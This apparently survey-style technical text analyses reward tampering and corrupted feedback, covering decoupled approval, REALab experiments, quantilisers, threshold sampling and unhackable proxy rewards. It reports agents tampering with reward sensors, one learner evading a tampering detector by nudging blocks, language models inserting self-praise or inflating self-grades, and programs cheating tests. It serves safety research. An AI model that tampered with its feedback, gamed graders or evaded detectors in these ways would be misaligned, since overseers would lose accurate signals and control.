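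The method of Uesato and colleagues uses *approval* as feedback. Approval is a number δ(a) that measures how much a supervisor favours action a after considering all its later consequences. The agent therefore only has to pick the action with the highest approval in the current round. In a bandit, approval replaces the true reward.

### Rating one action while taking another

The agent could describe each proposed action to a supervisor and carry it out only after the supervisor has rated it. Even an action that wrecks the rating system can't affect its own rating, because the supervisor has already given it. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical because a person would have to respond before every step. The method in Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also gives the reward between the choice of an action and its execution, but it doesn't require waiting for a person,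 because the reward is the agent's own prediction of the action's value.

*Decoupled approval* removes the wait in a different way. In each round, the agent

1. draws an action a from its current policy and takes it,
2. independently draws a query k from the same policy,
3. receives a rating of k, which taking a may have distorted, and uses it to adjust the probability of k.

In Uesato and colleagues' simplest example, arm one has an approval of 1 and arm two an approval of 0. Taking arm two adds 10 to the rating the agent receives in that round.

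| Arm taken | Rating if the query is arm one | Rating if the query is arm two |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 11 | 10 |

With coupled feedback, the agent always asks about the arm it has just taken. It sees 1 for arm one and 10 for arm two, and settles on arm two. With decoupled feedback, if the agent takes arm two with probability p, the average ratings are

1 + 10p for arm one and 10p for arm two.

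The difference is 1, the true difference in approval, whatever p is.

This works without any honest observer. A majority vote needs a limit on how many arms give false reports, but here taking arm one could add 3 to every rating and the average difference would still be 1. Instead, Uesato and colleagues make the strong assumption that the offset, which may depend on the action taken, is the same for every query.

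### Why the offset cancels

A *policy gradient* method adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π directly. After receiving the rating d of query k, the agent updates them by

θ ← θ + η · d · ∇ log π(k),

where η is the step size and ∇ log π(k) is the direction in which the parameters make k more likely. With an offset c(a) that depends on the action taken, the rating is d = δ(k) + c(a). Leaving out η, the average update is

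E[ δ(k) · ∇ log π(k) ] + E[ c(a) · ∇ log π(k) ].

The first term is the update the agent would make without tampering. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the second term splits into

E[ c(a) ] · E[ ∇ log π(k) ],

and its second factor is zero:

E[ ∇ log π(k) ] = Σ_k π(k) · ∇π(k)/π(k) = ∇ Σ_k π(k) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising every rating by the same amount can't make all the arms more likely, and it favours none of them on average. With coupled feedback, k and a are the same arm, so the expectation doesn't split and the offset stays in the update.

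The argument also covers lasting damage. If an earlier action broke the sensor, the offset depends on the past, which the current query cannot change.

Suppose the two arms are equally likely and the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of arm one. Then ∇ log π is 0.5 for arm one and −0.5 for arm two. The average coupled update is

( 1 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 ) / 2 = −2.25,

which moves the policy towards arm two. The four combinations of action and query in the decoupled case give updates of 0.5, 0, 5.5 and −5. Their average is 0.25, exactly as it would be without tampering.

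The individual updates are much noisier, though. Their standard deviation is about 3.7, compared with 0.25 without tampering, so the agent needs about 220 times as many rounds to estimate the direction equally well. Subtracting the average rating from each reading, a common way to reduce noise, lowers the standard deviation to 2.5. The noise from tampering also decreases as the policy moves towards arm one, because the agent then takes arm two less often.

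The shower sensor that sticks at its maximum doesn't fit the assumption, since it replaces the rating instead of adding to it. In a two-arm version, decoupling still gives the better arm the higher average. If taking arm two makes every rating read 10, the averages are (1 − p) + 10p for arm one and 10p for arm two. The difference, 1 − p, shrinks as tampering becomes more common but stays positive unless the agent always takes arm two.

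### How a changing policy lets tampering back in

Uesato and colleagues also give a version for Q-learning, which usually picks the arm with the highest estimated rating. They tested it on the two-arm example in 100 runs with random starting estimates. A run counts as successful if the agent favoured arm one on more than 80% of the steps.

| Method | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, coupled | 0% |
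| Q-learning, decoupled, without correction | 15% |
| Q-learning, decoupled, with correction | 98% |
| Policy gradient, coupled | 0% |
| Policy gradient, decoupled | 95% |

The 15% is surprising because in each round the agent draws the query independently of the action, and the offset is the same for both queries. It results from *confounding*, since both draws depend on the current policy, which changes during training. When the agent favours arm two, it takes that arm and asks about it more often. Over the whole run, queries about arm two therefore coincide with the offset more often than queries about arm one do.

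Suppose the agent picks arm one with probability 0.9 in the first half of a run and 0.1 in the second half, both when it acts and when it queries.

| Rounds | Average rating of arm one | Average rating of arm two |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 2 | 1 |
| Second half | 10 | 9 |
| Whole run, unweighted | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Whole run, with the correction | 6 | 5 |

Arm one is rated 1 higher than arm two in each half. But nine tenths of arm one's ratings come from the first half, when ratings are low, and nine tenths of arm two's come from the second half, when ratings are high. The *importance correction* divides the size of each update by the probability of the query. Rare queries then count for more, so both halves carry equal weight for each arm and the difference between the arms is 1 again.

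Without the correction, the estimates cycled in the actual runs. While the agent favoured arm two, almost every rating included the offset of 10, and an occasional query about arm one returned 11. Arm one's estimate slowly rose until it overtook arm two's. The agent then switched to arm one, the offset disappeared, and arm one's estimate, which the agent now updated often, fell sharply. Arm two's estimate was still high, so the agent switched back.

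What the uncorrected version learned depended on its initial estimates. It often learned to prefer arm one when those estimates already favored it, whereas coupled Q-learning went straight to arm two from the same start. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the true differences in approval. The policy gradient version needs no correction because each update uses only the current policy. Its few failures occurred when the agent started with such a strong preference for arm two that it hardly explored arm one.

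Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, in which the offsets were larger than the rewards. They counted an agent as successful if it earned more than 80% of the approver's true reward. The decoupled policy gradient succeeded in all of the environments and the coupled one in 35%.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

The main experiment, also from 2020, used REALab, a simulated 3D environment in which the distance between two blocks stores each feedback rating. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

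The agent's task was to collect apples. Small apples in a large room were worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor unlocked a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the agent did best by collecting the small apples first.

The approval came from a neural network, not a person. The network had learned the task with direct access to the true reward, and it did not penalize tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The results are averages over two training runs.

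| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, coupled approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled, without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Q-learning, decoupled, with correction | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, coupled approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

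The last agent received its reward directly and had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental collisions. The decoupled policy gradient tampered no more often than that. Decoupled Q-learning did somewhat worse, perhaps because the correction is less effective when a neural network makes the estimates.

Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning appeared before decoupling, in the coupled approval agents. These agents optimised only one step at a time, so they did not seek out the blocks, but they did tamper when blocks lay on their way to the apples. Decoupling then cut the tampering rate by more than half for Q-learning and by two thirds for policy gradients. These reductions are well above the variation between training runs, which was under three percentage points for the approval agents. The gain in return for policy gradients, from 13.4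 to 13.7, is not well above the variation between runs.

Decoupling made no such difference in a second task, where the agent had to collect some objects and avoid others, and the approver did penalise tampering. Every approval agent tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupled feedback, compared with 68% for standard reinforcement learning. A supervisor that can recognise tampering may therefore be enough to prevent most of it, even without decoupling.

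Penalising detected tampering may also fail, as another agent in the apple task shows. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering, then used it to penalise a standard learner and end the episode whenever it detected any. The detector had caught every episode with tampering when tested on a separate agent. The learner trained against it still tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without triggering the detector. It spun between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time, whereas the standard agent trained without the detector had moved one block to where it wanted it.

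Decoupled approval doesn't depend on detection, but it also doesn't discourage tampering. If both arms in the earlier example had an approval of 1, the average update would be zero, and nothing would steer the agent away from arm two. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) accordingly treats decoupled approval as one of several methods that remove the incentive to influence a sensitive part of the environment, which here is the mechanism that generates the reward.

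The form of the feedback also matters. Agents that learned by imitation received, through the same blocks, the number of the action to copy. Shifting all the approval ratings by 2 leaves their order unchanged, but shifting an action number by 2 changes which action is demonstrated. These agents earned about a quarter to a half of the return they got with secure feedback.

### When the approval is wrong

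The theory assumes that the supervisor understands the environment well enough that the most approved action is the best one. Decoupling cancels errors caused by the action taken, but not errors in judging the queried action. If the supervisor mistakenly gives arm two a 2 instead of a 0, the average ratings are 1 + 10p and 2 + 10p, and the agent learns to prefer arm two.

Decoupling can even make accurate judgement harder, because the supervisor has to rate actions whose results nobody sees. Letting the supervisor see the results would help, but it would also give the agent a way to influence the ratings. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes decoupled approval as a "particularly pure version" of process-based feedback, which rates individual actions rather than their results.

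*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The data were biased so that using nationality improved the score. In one version, approval depended on outcomes. A frozen model accepted or rejected the application using each rewritten text, and the score of its decision served as the approval for that text. The paper calls this "conceptually related" to decoupled approval, because the approval doesn't depend on the trained model's own next step.

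The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions changed accordingly. This did not happen when the approval came from another language model's opinion of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out. The experiment did not test decoupled approval, since it did not use independently drawn queries.

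People can't rate every action, so a practical system would probably learn a model of their approval, which adds errors. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced exact approval with learned classifiers in a small grid world where an agent can block a camera and then score twice. With exact approval, the agent did what the designers intended in 99.9% of episodes. The best agent with learned approval did so in 11.9%. It had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million for the exact version, so short training may explain the shortfall more than inaccurate approval does. It never blocked the camera to score twice, but an agent that usually fails at the task gives little evidence that learned approval is safe.

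### Actions that inflate their own rating

The other assumption is that an action distorts all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only their own rating. They call these *self-aggrandizing* actions. In a two-arm example, arm one again has an approval of 1 and arm two has 0, but taking arm two now adds 10 only to arm two's own rating.

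| Arm taken | Rating if the query is arm one | Rating if the query is arm two |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 1 | 10 |

The average rating of arm one is 1, and that of arm two is 10p, where p is the probability of taking arm two. If p is above 0.1, arm two looks better. The agent then takes it more often, which raises its average rating further. If p starts at 0.05, the averages are 1 and 0.5, and the agent moves towards arm one. If p starts at 0.5, the averages are 1 and 5, and the agent moves towards arm two.

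Decoupling still helps a little, since coupled feedback would be 1 against 10 at any p. In general, if arm one's approval is higher by Δ and the self-inflating offset is b, the agent moves in the right direction only while p is below Δ/b. With an offset of 1,000, that threshold would be one in a thousand. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantees could still hold if self-inflating actions are rare enough, and that this may explain the good results in REALab, where the assumption does not strictly hold either. They leave the proof to future work.

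In this example, discarding every round in which the action and the query are the same arm leaves the correct ratings, 1 for arm one and 0 for arm two. But it can make the agent fail in the case that decoupled approval handles well. If taking arm one adds 10 to every rating, the agent keeps ratings of arm two only from rounds in which it took arm one, and these are 10. Its remaining ratings of arm one are 1, so it wrongly chooses arm two.

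### Ratings of text

A language model's answer may inflate its own rating even if no one acts on the answer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes this problem in training a model to predict how an environment will respond to an agent, with another language model judging the predictions. The model being trained can learn to insert praise for its own predictions, which raises its score without making the predictions more accurate. The paper's remedies include basing part of the reward on fixed rules that the judge's biases cannot affect.

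In the two-arm example, self-praise would give arm two a rating of 10 whichever arm the agent took. Neither decoupling, at any value of p, nor asking before acting would then give any protection, because the supervisor has to read the text that distorts the rating. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) notes that reward models and step-by-step supervision both take model-written text as input. Any such system could therefore have this weakness.

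Human feedback can reward a bias in the same way. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a language model gave both biased and unbiased responses to some prompts, and the reward model scored the biased ones higher. An independently drawn query would get the same inflated score if it were biased. The paper instead looks for tampering by testing whether a model's responses fall into two distinct groups with different rewards. The groups were clearly separated on 50 prompts for the tampering model and on two for an ordinary one.

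In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) studied an extreme form of self-inflation, in which a model grades its own answer and receives the grade as its reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, sentiment classification and summarisation. On summarisation, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for a model rewarded by an external measure.

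In another condition, the models still graded themselves, but the grades did not affect the reward. On summarisation, the grades then exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they were the reward. Removing the incentive to inflate grades therefore still left the models considerably overconfident. An independent query would not have been enough here, because a queried answer with a self-assigned grade of 1 also earns 1. The grade has to come from a source other than the model. Both models were small, and Africa and Ting warn that more capable ones might inflate their grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether developers deploy them.

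No one seems to have published a test of independent query sampling on a language model. It would probably add little in ordinary preference training, because a reward model scores each answer before it has affected anyone, much as in the scheme where the agent asks before it acts. It could matter for a coding agent whose commands run on the same machine that calculates its score, or for an assistant whose replies reach the people who rate it. If a flattering reply makes a user rate every later answer more generously, the error is an offset that decoupling would cancel on average, but decoupling would not cancel the error if the user overrates only the flattering replies.

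## Does choosing at random among good options limit the damage?

Decoupled feedback and verified readings both give the learner information that ordinary rewards don't contain. If designers can't supply such information, the learner can rely less on its readings by choosing at random among the arms that score well. In the ten-arm example, a learner that chooses evenly among arms seven to ten, which have the four highest readings, averages 0.6 per round, compared with 0 for always pulling the corrupt arm ten and 0.45 for choosing evenly among all ten.

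### Taylor's quantiliser

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this kind of agent in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Ordinary trading rarely causes crashes, so an agent that stays close to ordinary trading should rarely cause one.

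A *quantiliser* needs a *base distribution*, B, which gives each option a some probability B(a). The base might describe what people do in the same situation. The designers also choose a fraction α between 0 and 1. The quantiliser then

1. ranks the options by observed reward,
2. goes down the ranking until the options it has passed have a total base probability of α,
3. picks one of these options at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

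With α = 0.1, a quantilizer picks at random from the top 10% of its base distribution, ranked by score. With α = 1, it follows the base distribution exactly. As α approaches 0, it converges on the highest-scoring option that has nonzero probability under the base distribution.

The last option may be only partly included. For example, with ten equally likely arms and α = 0.25, arms ten and nine each get probability 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, and arm eight gets the remaining 0.2. If several options tie at the boundary, Taylor allows any order among them, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the probability between them in proportion to their base probabilities.

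### Why harm rises at most 1/α times

If π_α(a) is the probability that the quantiliser picks option a, then

π_α(a) ≤ B(a)/α.

This limit, B(a)/α, is the *density cap*. Options above the boundary have exactly this probability, and options below it have none. The boundary option gets the remaining probability, which can't exceed its own cap because the base probabilities of the boundary option and those above it add up to at least α.

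Now let h(a) be the harm that option a does and that the observed reward leaves out. If h(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides of the density cap by h(a) and adding up over all options gives

Σ_a π_α(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/α) · Σ_a B(a)·h(a).

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/α times that of the base distribution. Suppose ordinary trading causes a crash in one in a million decisions. A quantiliser with α = 0.01 then causes a crash in at most one in 10,000 decisions, however well the strategies that cause crashes score. A maximiser can cause a crash in every decision if one of those strategies scores highest.

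The designers don't have to know which options are harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result that no other strategy gives a better guarantee when they lack this knowledge. If a strategy makes some option 1/α times as likely as the base does, all the harm might come from that option, and the strategy's expected harm would then be 1/α times the base's. Among strategies with the same cap on this ratio, the quantiliser has the highest observed reward, because it gives the best-scoring options as much probability as the cap allows before it moves down the ranking.

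A strategy that picks an option the base never picks has no guarantee, because that option's harm doesn't count towards the base's average and so could be arbitrarily large. A quantiliser therefore can't use a new strategy, even an excellent one, unless the base would sometimes pick it.

The bound also depends on the observed reward leaving out only harms. If it leaves out benefits too, a base can look harmless because the two cancel. Suppose 90% of the base's options have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 10% have a hidden cost of 9. The base's average hidden effect is zero, but if the costly options score highest, a quantiliser with α = 0.1 picks only those and loses 9 every time. Carey proves that this is the worst possible case. If hidden benefits are at most c and the base's average hidden effect is at least −k, the quantiliser's average hidden effect is at least

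−k/α − (1 − α)·c/α,

which is −9 for k = 0, c = 1 and α = 0.1. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, this guarantee disappears. In that case, designers may be better off copying the base. If the hidden cost of any option is limited, even maximising has a guarantee, because it can't lose more than that limit. Carey shows that the best guarantee then comes from either maximising or copying the base, and not from a quantiliser between the two.

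### A base that already does harm

How well a quantiliser works depends mostly on how often its base distribution picks harmful options. Changing only the base distribution and α in the ten-arm example shows this.

| Base distribution | α | Chance of arm ten | True reward, quantiliser | True reward, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All arms equally likely | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| All arms equally likely | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
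| Arm ten once in 1,000 picks, the others equally often | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Arm ten in half of all picks, the others equally often | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The quantiliser picks arm nine 99% of the time and collects almost the maximum of 0.9 when the base rarely picks arm ten. But if the base picks arm ten half the time, the quantiliser always picks arm ten and does worse than the base.

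If harmful options make up a share s of the base and all of them score at the top, the quantiliser picks a harmful one with probability s/α, or always if α is s or less. Lowering α raises the observed reward but also the possible harm. For example, if 1% of the programs in a dataset pass their tests by cheating and these get the highest scores, a quantiliser with that dataset as its base and α = 0.01 would always pick a program that cheats.

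Rare harm can also be unacceptable if it is severe or the agent makes many choices. The trading quantiliser may cause a crash as often as once in 10,000 decisions. Over a million decisions, that is up to 100 expected crashes, compared with one for ordinary trading.

A uniform base gives more weight to any type of outcome that has many variants, so it isn't neutral. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* analyses quantilisers with a uniform base, among other agents, for such a tendency. Human behaviour is a more natural base if people usually avoid the harms that the reward leaves out.

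Carey tested this with human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. In one of them, the observed reward was for a one-legged robot leaning forward at the ankle, while the true reward was for staying up and hopping far. An ordinary reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers learned to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest observed reward, and they achieved more true reward than the reinforcement learner in all three tasks.

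Quantilisers compared less well with imitating all the demonstrations. A quantiliser with α = 0.01 did much better than imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of these was Video Pinball, where the hidden effect was a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The theoretical case for quantilisers was strongest there, because it was the only task in which hidden benefits were ruled out. The claim in the abstract that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is true of reinforcement learning but not of imitation.

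Carey notes that these agents had only samples from the base and only approximated a true quantiliser. With 380 recorded games of pinball, α = 0.1 would leave 38 to learn from, which may be too few. One writer says that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem, in a reply to a reader on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Best-of-n sampling, which draws several options from the base and keeps the highest-scoring one, is easier to do and also limits how much more likely any option becomes.

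### Sampling above a threshold

Everitt and colleagues adapt the quantiliser to problems with corrupt rewards. Their agent tries every arm, then picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays with it. This is Taylor's quantiliser with a uniform base distribution, except that the designers set a minimum reward instead of a top fraction of arms. In the ten-arm example, a threshold of 0.7 and a fraction of 0.4 both limit the choice to arms seven to ten.

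Their guarantee requires that at most q arms are corrupt. It also requires that high rewards are plentiful, which means, as for the six-armed bandit, that at most a share δ of the arms are worth less than δ.

Suppose m arms have an observed reward of at least δ. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case these are worth 0. The others are worth at least δ, so the agent's expected true reward per round, once it has settled on an arm, is at least

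δ · (1 − q/m).

Because high rewards are plentiful, m is at least (1 − δ)·n, which gives

δ · ( 1 − q/((1 − δ)·n) ).

If x stands for 1 − δ, this equals

1 + q/n − x − (q/n)/x,

which is largest when x = √(q/n). The best threshold is therefore δ = 1 − √(q/n), and the expected true reward is at least (1 − √(q/n))². No arm is worth more than 1, so the average regret per round is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

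The proof by Everitt and colleagues skips a step. The assumption is about true rewards, but m counts arms by observed reward, and corruption could push a good arm's observed reward below δ. The bound still holds because each good arm hidden this way uses up one of the q errors, leaving fewer to lift worthless arms above δ. The share of bad arms above δ is highest when no good arm is hidden, and even then it is below q/((1 − δ)·n).

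For n = 100 arms and q = 1 corrupt arm, a threshold of 0.9 gives the strongest guarantee. At least ten arms reach it, and at most one of them is bad, so the agent collects at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per round and loses at most 0.19.

| Threshold (δ) | Arms that reach it, at least | Largest chance of a bad arm | Guaranteed true reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
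| 0.8 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The threshold has to be high enough to exclude most mediocre arms, but raising it too far leaves so few arms that the corrupt one makes up a large share of them.

With one corrupt arm in a thousand, the largest regret falls to about 0.06. Everitt and colleagues contrast this with the maximiser and the Bayesian learner, whose regret can be close to 1 under the same assumptions. But the designers must know q to set the threshold, and the loss continues every round, so a regret of 0.19 per round adds up to 190 over a thousand rounds.

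The assumption about plentiful rewards implies that the average arm is worth at least 0.5, so an agent that ignores the readings and chooses uniformly among all arms loses at most 0.5 per round. The threshold agent's bound is better than this only if fewer than about 8.6% of the arms are corrupt.

In the ten-arm example, a tenth of the arms are corrupt. The formula gives a threshold of 1 − √0.1 ≈ 0.68, so the agent picks among arms seven to ten, as in the example at the start. It loses 0.3 per round, well within the bound of 0.53 and better than the 0.45 that uniform choice loses. (The true rewards narrowly miss the assumption, because arm ten is worth 0, but the proof only needs enough readings above the threshold, and there are enough here.)

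Choosing at random among good options works less well in the six-armed bandit. With q = 2, the threshold is about 0.42, and the agent picks at random among arms three to six. If arms one and six are corrupt, it loses about 0.46 per round, while choosing uniformly among all six arms loses about 0.42. The agent does worse because the threshold excludes arm one, which is worth 1, and keeps arm six.

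All these figures are averages over the agent's random choice. In a single run of the ten-arm example, the agent has a one in four chance of settling on arm ten and collecting nothing from then on. In a bandit, it could avoid this by picking again in every round. The expected regret would be the same, but the agent would pull arm ten in about a quarter of the rounds instead of all or none.

### Errors that end up at the top

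Randomising helps only if corruption tends to affect the arms that a maximiser would choose. Suppose 100 arms have observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and every reading is correct except possibly one, for an arm whose true reward is 0.

| Worthless arm | True reward of the highest reading | True reward of a random pick from readings of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.95 |
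| One arm at random | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| The arm with the highest reading | 0 | 0.86 |

If the worthless arm is equally likely to be any of the 100, choosing at random lowers the expected reward by 0.05 per round and has no benefit. If the worthless arm is always the one with the highest reading, choosing at random raises the expected reward by 0.86. When either case is possible, choosing at random is better on average if the second has a probability above about 5%.

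Everitt and colleagues compare choosing at random among good options to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, which is fast on average but slow for certain lists. Shuffling makes no difference if the list's order is already random, but it protects against the orders that make Quicksort slow. They argue that corrupt rewards resemble these bad orders, because the corrupt states in their examples are exactly the ones the agent prefers.

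Random sensor failures can lead a maximiser to a worthless arm even without an adversary, because a sensor stuck at 1 puts its arm at the top of the ranking, whichever arm that is.

### Many actions that lead to one corrupt state

Common learning algorithms already use some randomness. An *epsilon-greedy* learner usually picks the option it estimates to be best, but picks uniformly at random in a small fraction of rounds. A *softmax* learner picks every option with some probability, which rises with its estimated value. Everitt and colleagues use a small example to show that neither gives the protection that their quantiliser does.

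In a version with ten actions, one action leads to an uncorrupted state where the observed and true rewards are both 0.9. The other nine all lead to the same corrupt state, where the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

| Method | Chance of the honest state | True reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, random in a tenth of rounds | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | below 0.1 | below 0.09 |
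| Uniform choice among the ten actions | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Uniform choice between the two states | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The epsilon-greedy learner goes to the corrupt state in every non-random round and in nine tenths of the random ones. Softmax can at best come close to uniform choice, because each of the nine actions with the higher reading is always more likely to be chosen than the honest one. Adding more actions that lead to the corrupt state makes all three methods that choose among actions worse, but doesn't affect a choice between states.

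The quantiliser therefore does better because it counts states, not because it is more random. If it treated each action as an arm, all ten would pass a threshold of 0.9, and it would reach the honest state only once in ten picks on average. One of the two states is corrupt, compared with nine of the ten actions.

A guarantee in terms of q/n therefore depends on how the modeller divides behaviour into arms. A language model could word the same trick in thousands of ways, so if each text is an arm, a random choice among high-scoring texts will probably be one of those wordings. Choosing at random among complete policies has the same weakness, as the earlier grid example showed.

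Taylor's version makes this dependence explicit through the base distribution. If the base gives the corrupt state a total probability of 0.01, a quantiliser with α = 0.1 goes there at most a tenth of the time, whether one action leads there or nine do. The designers still have to justify the 0.01, and giving every action the same probability would raise it to 0.9.

### The grid experiment

Everitt and colleagues also tested the threshold agent on their 25-tile grid, with one corrupt tile and one, two or four goal tiles. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. The last column is the expected result for an agent that is equally likely to settle on any of the goal tiles or the corrupt tile.

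| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

The quantiliser did better than Q-learning and softmax in every case. Its results also varied far more between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45 for two and four goal tiles. This is expected because a run that settles on a goal tile collects about 0.9 per step, while a run that settles on the corrupt tile collects nothing.

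Everitt's formula gives a threshold of 0.8, because one corrupt tile in 25 makes √(q/n) = 0.2. The true reward is guaranteed to be at least 0.64 if high rewards are plentiful, but most tiles in the grid are worth only 0.1, so the guarantee doesn't apply. With one or two goal tiles, even choosing with exactly equal probability would give less than 0.64.

No tile has a reading between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds select the same tiles and should give the same results apart from chance. With two and four goal tiles, the results were reasonably close to those of an even choice. But with one goal tile, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced the true reward from 0.378 to 0.049.

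Observed and true reward differ only on the corrupt tile, where they differ by 1, so the gap between their averages is the share of time the agent spent on that tile. With one goal tile, the agent spent 46% of its time on the corrupt tile for δ = 0.2, 81% for δ = 0.5 and 93% for δ = 0.8. An even choice would give about 50%.

Chance can't plausibly account for this. A true reward of 0.049 corresponds to settling on the goal tile in about five runs out of 100. If the choice were even, the probability of five or fewer such runs would be less than one in 10²². Everitt and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy, and the conference version of their paper reports only the results for four goal tiles.

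The result for one goal tile remains unexplained. The agent may often have failed to find that tile, which would leave the corrupt tile as its only choice. But that alone wouldn't explain why the threshold mattered, since a tile the agent never visits is missing at every threshold. The agent may also have compared the threshold with an inaccurate estimate of the goal tile's reward, though the normal results for two and four goal tiles count against this.

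## How hard can a misspecified or learned reward be optimised?

A quantiliser needs a base distribution and a score for each option. Developers who train a language model on human preferences have both, because the original model gives every possible answer some probability and the reward model scores each one. In the contextual bandit described earlier, where each complete answer is an arm, this score is the observed reward.

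Each possible answer is an arm, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 answers of 100 tokens. A large preference dataset might hold 61,000 comparisons, so the reward model has to estimate the value of almost every arm from similar ones.

Developers usually raise the score while keeping the trained model close to the original. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the standard objective for a prompt as choosing the policy π that maximises

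E_π[ r-hat(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ B), with KL(π ‖ B) = Σ_y π(y) · ln( π(y)/B(y) ).

Here y is an answer, B is the original model's distribution over answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from B, in nats. How well such a penalty works depends on the kind of errors in the scores.

### A proxy that ranks every arm correctly

The simplest solution would be a proxy reward that needs no penalty. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if a change of policy that raises its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A bandit with three arms is enough to show that this condition is demanding.

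| Arm | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the arms correctly, so a learner that fully maximises it will pick arm A. But a policy that picks A 70% of the time and C the rest of the time earns 0.7 in both proxy and true reward. Always picking B earns 0.8 by the proxy and only 0.5 in true reward, so a learner that moves from the first policy to the second raises its proxy reward while lowering its true reward.

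The reason is that a policy's expected reward is linear in its arm probabilities:

J(π) = Σ_a π(a) · r(a).

We can picture the policies as points in a triangle, with one corner for each of the three arms. Policies with equal true reward lie on parallel straight lines, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, some small step from any policy inside the triangle will raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

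The lines run in the same direction only if the proxy equals c·r + d for some constants c and d, or if the true reward is constant. If c is positive, the two rewards always rise together and are equivalent. If c is zero, the proxy is constant and there is nothing to optimise. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only exceptions over the set of all stochastic policies, in any finite MDP. (Their abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows equivalent rewards too.)

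Considering only policies that already score well doesn't help. A policy that picks A 95% of the time and C otherwise earns a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.95. Switching to A 80% of the time and B otherwise raises the proxy reward to 0.96 but lowers the true reward to 0.90.

The result changes if the learner can choose only from a finite set of policies. For example, if it must always pick the same arm, the proxy in the table is safe because it ranks the arms correctly. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

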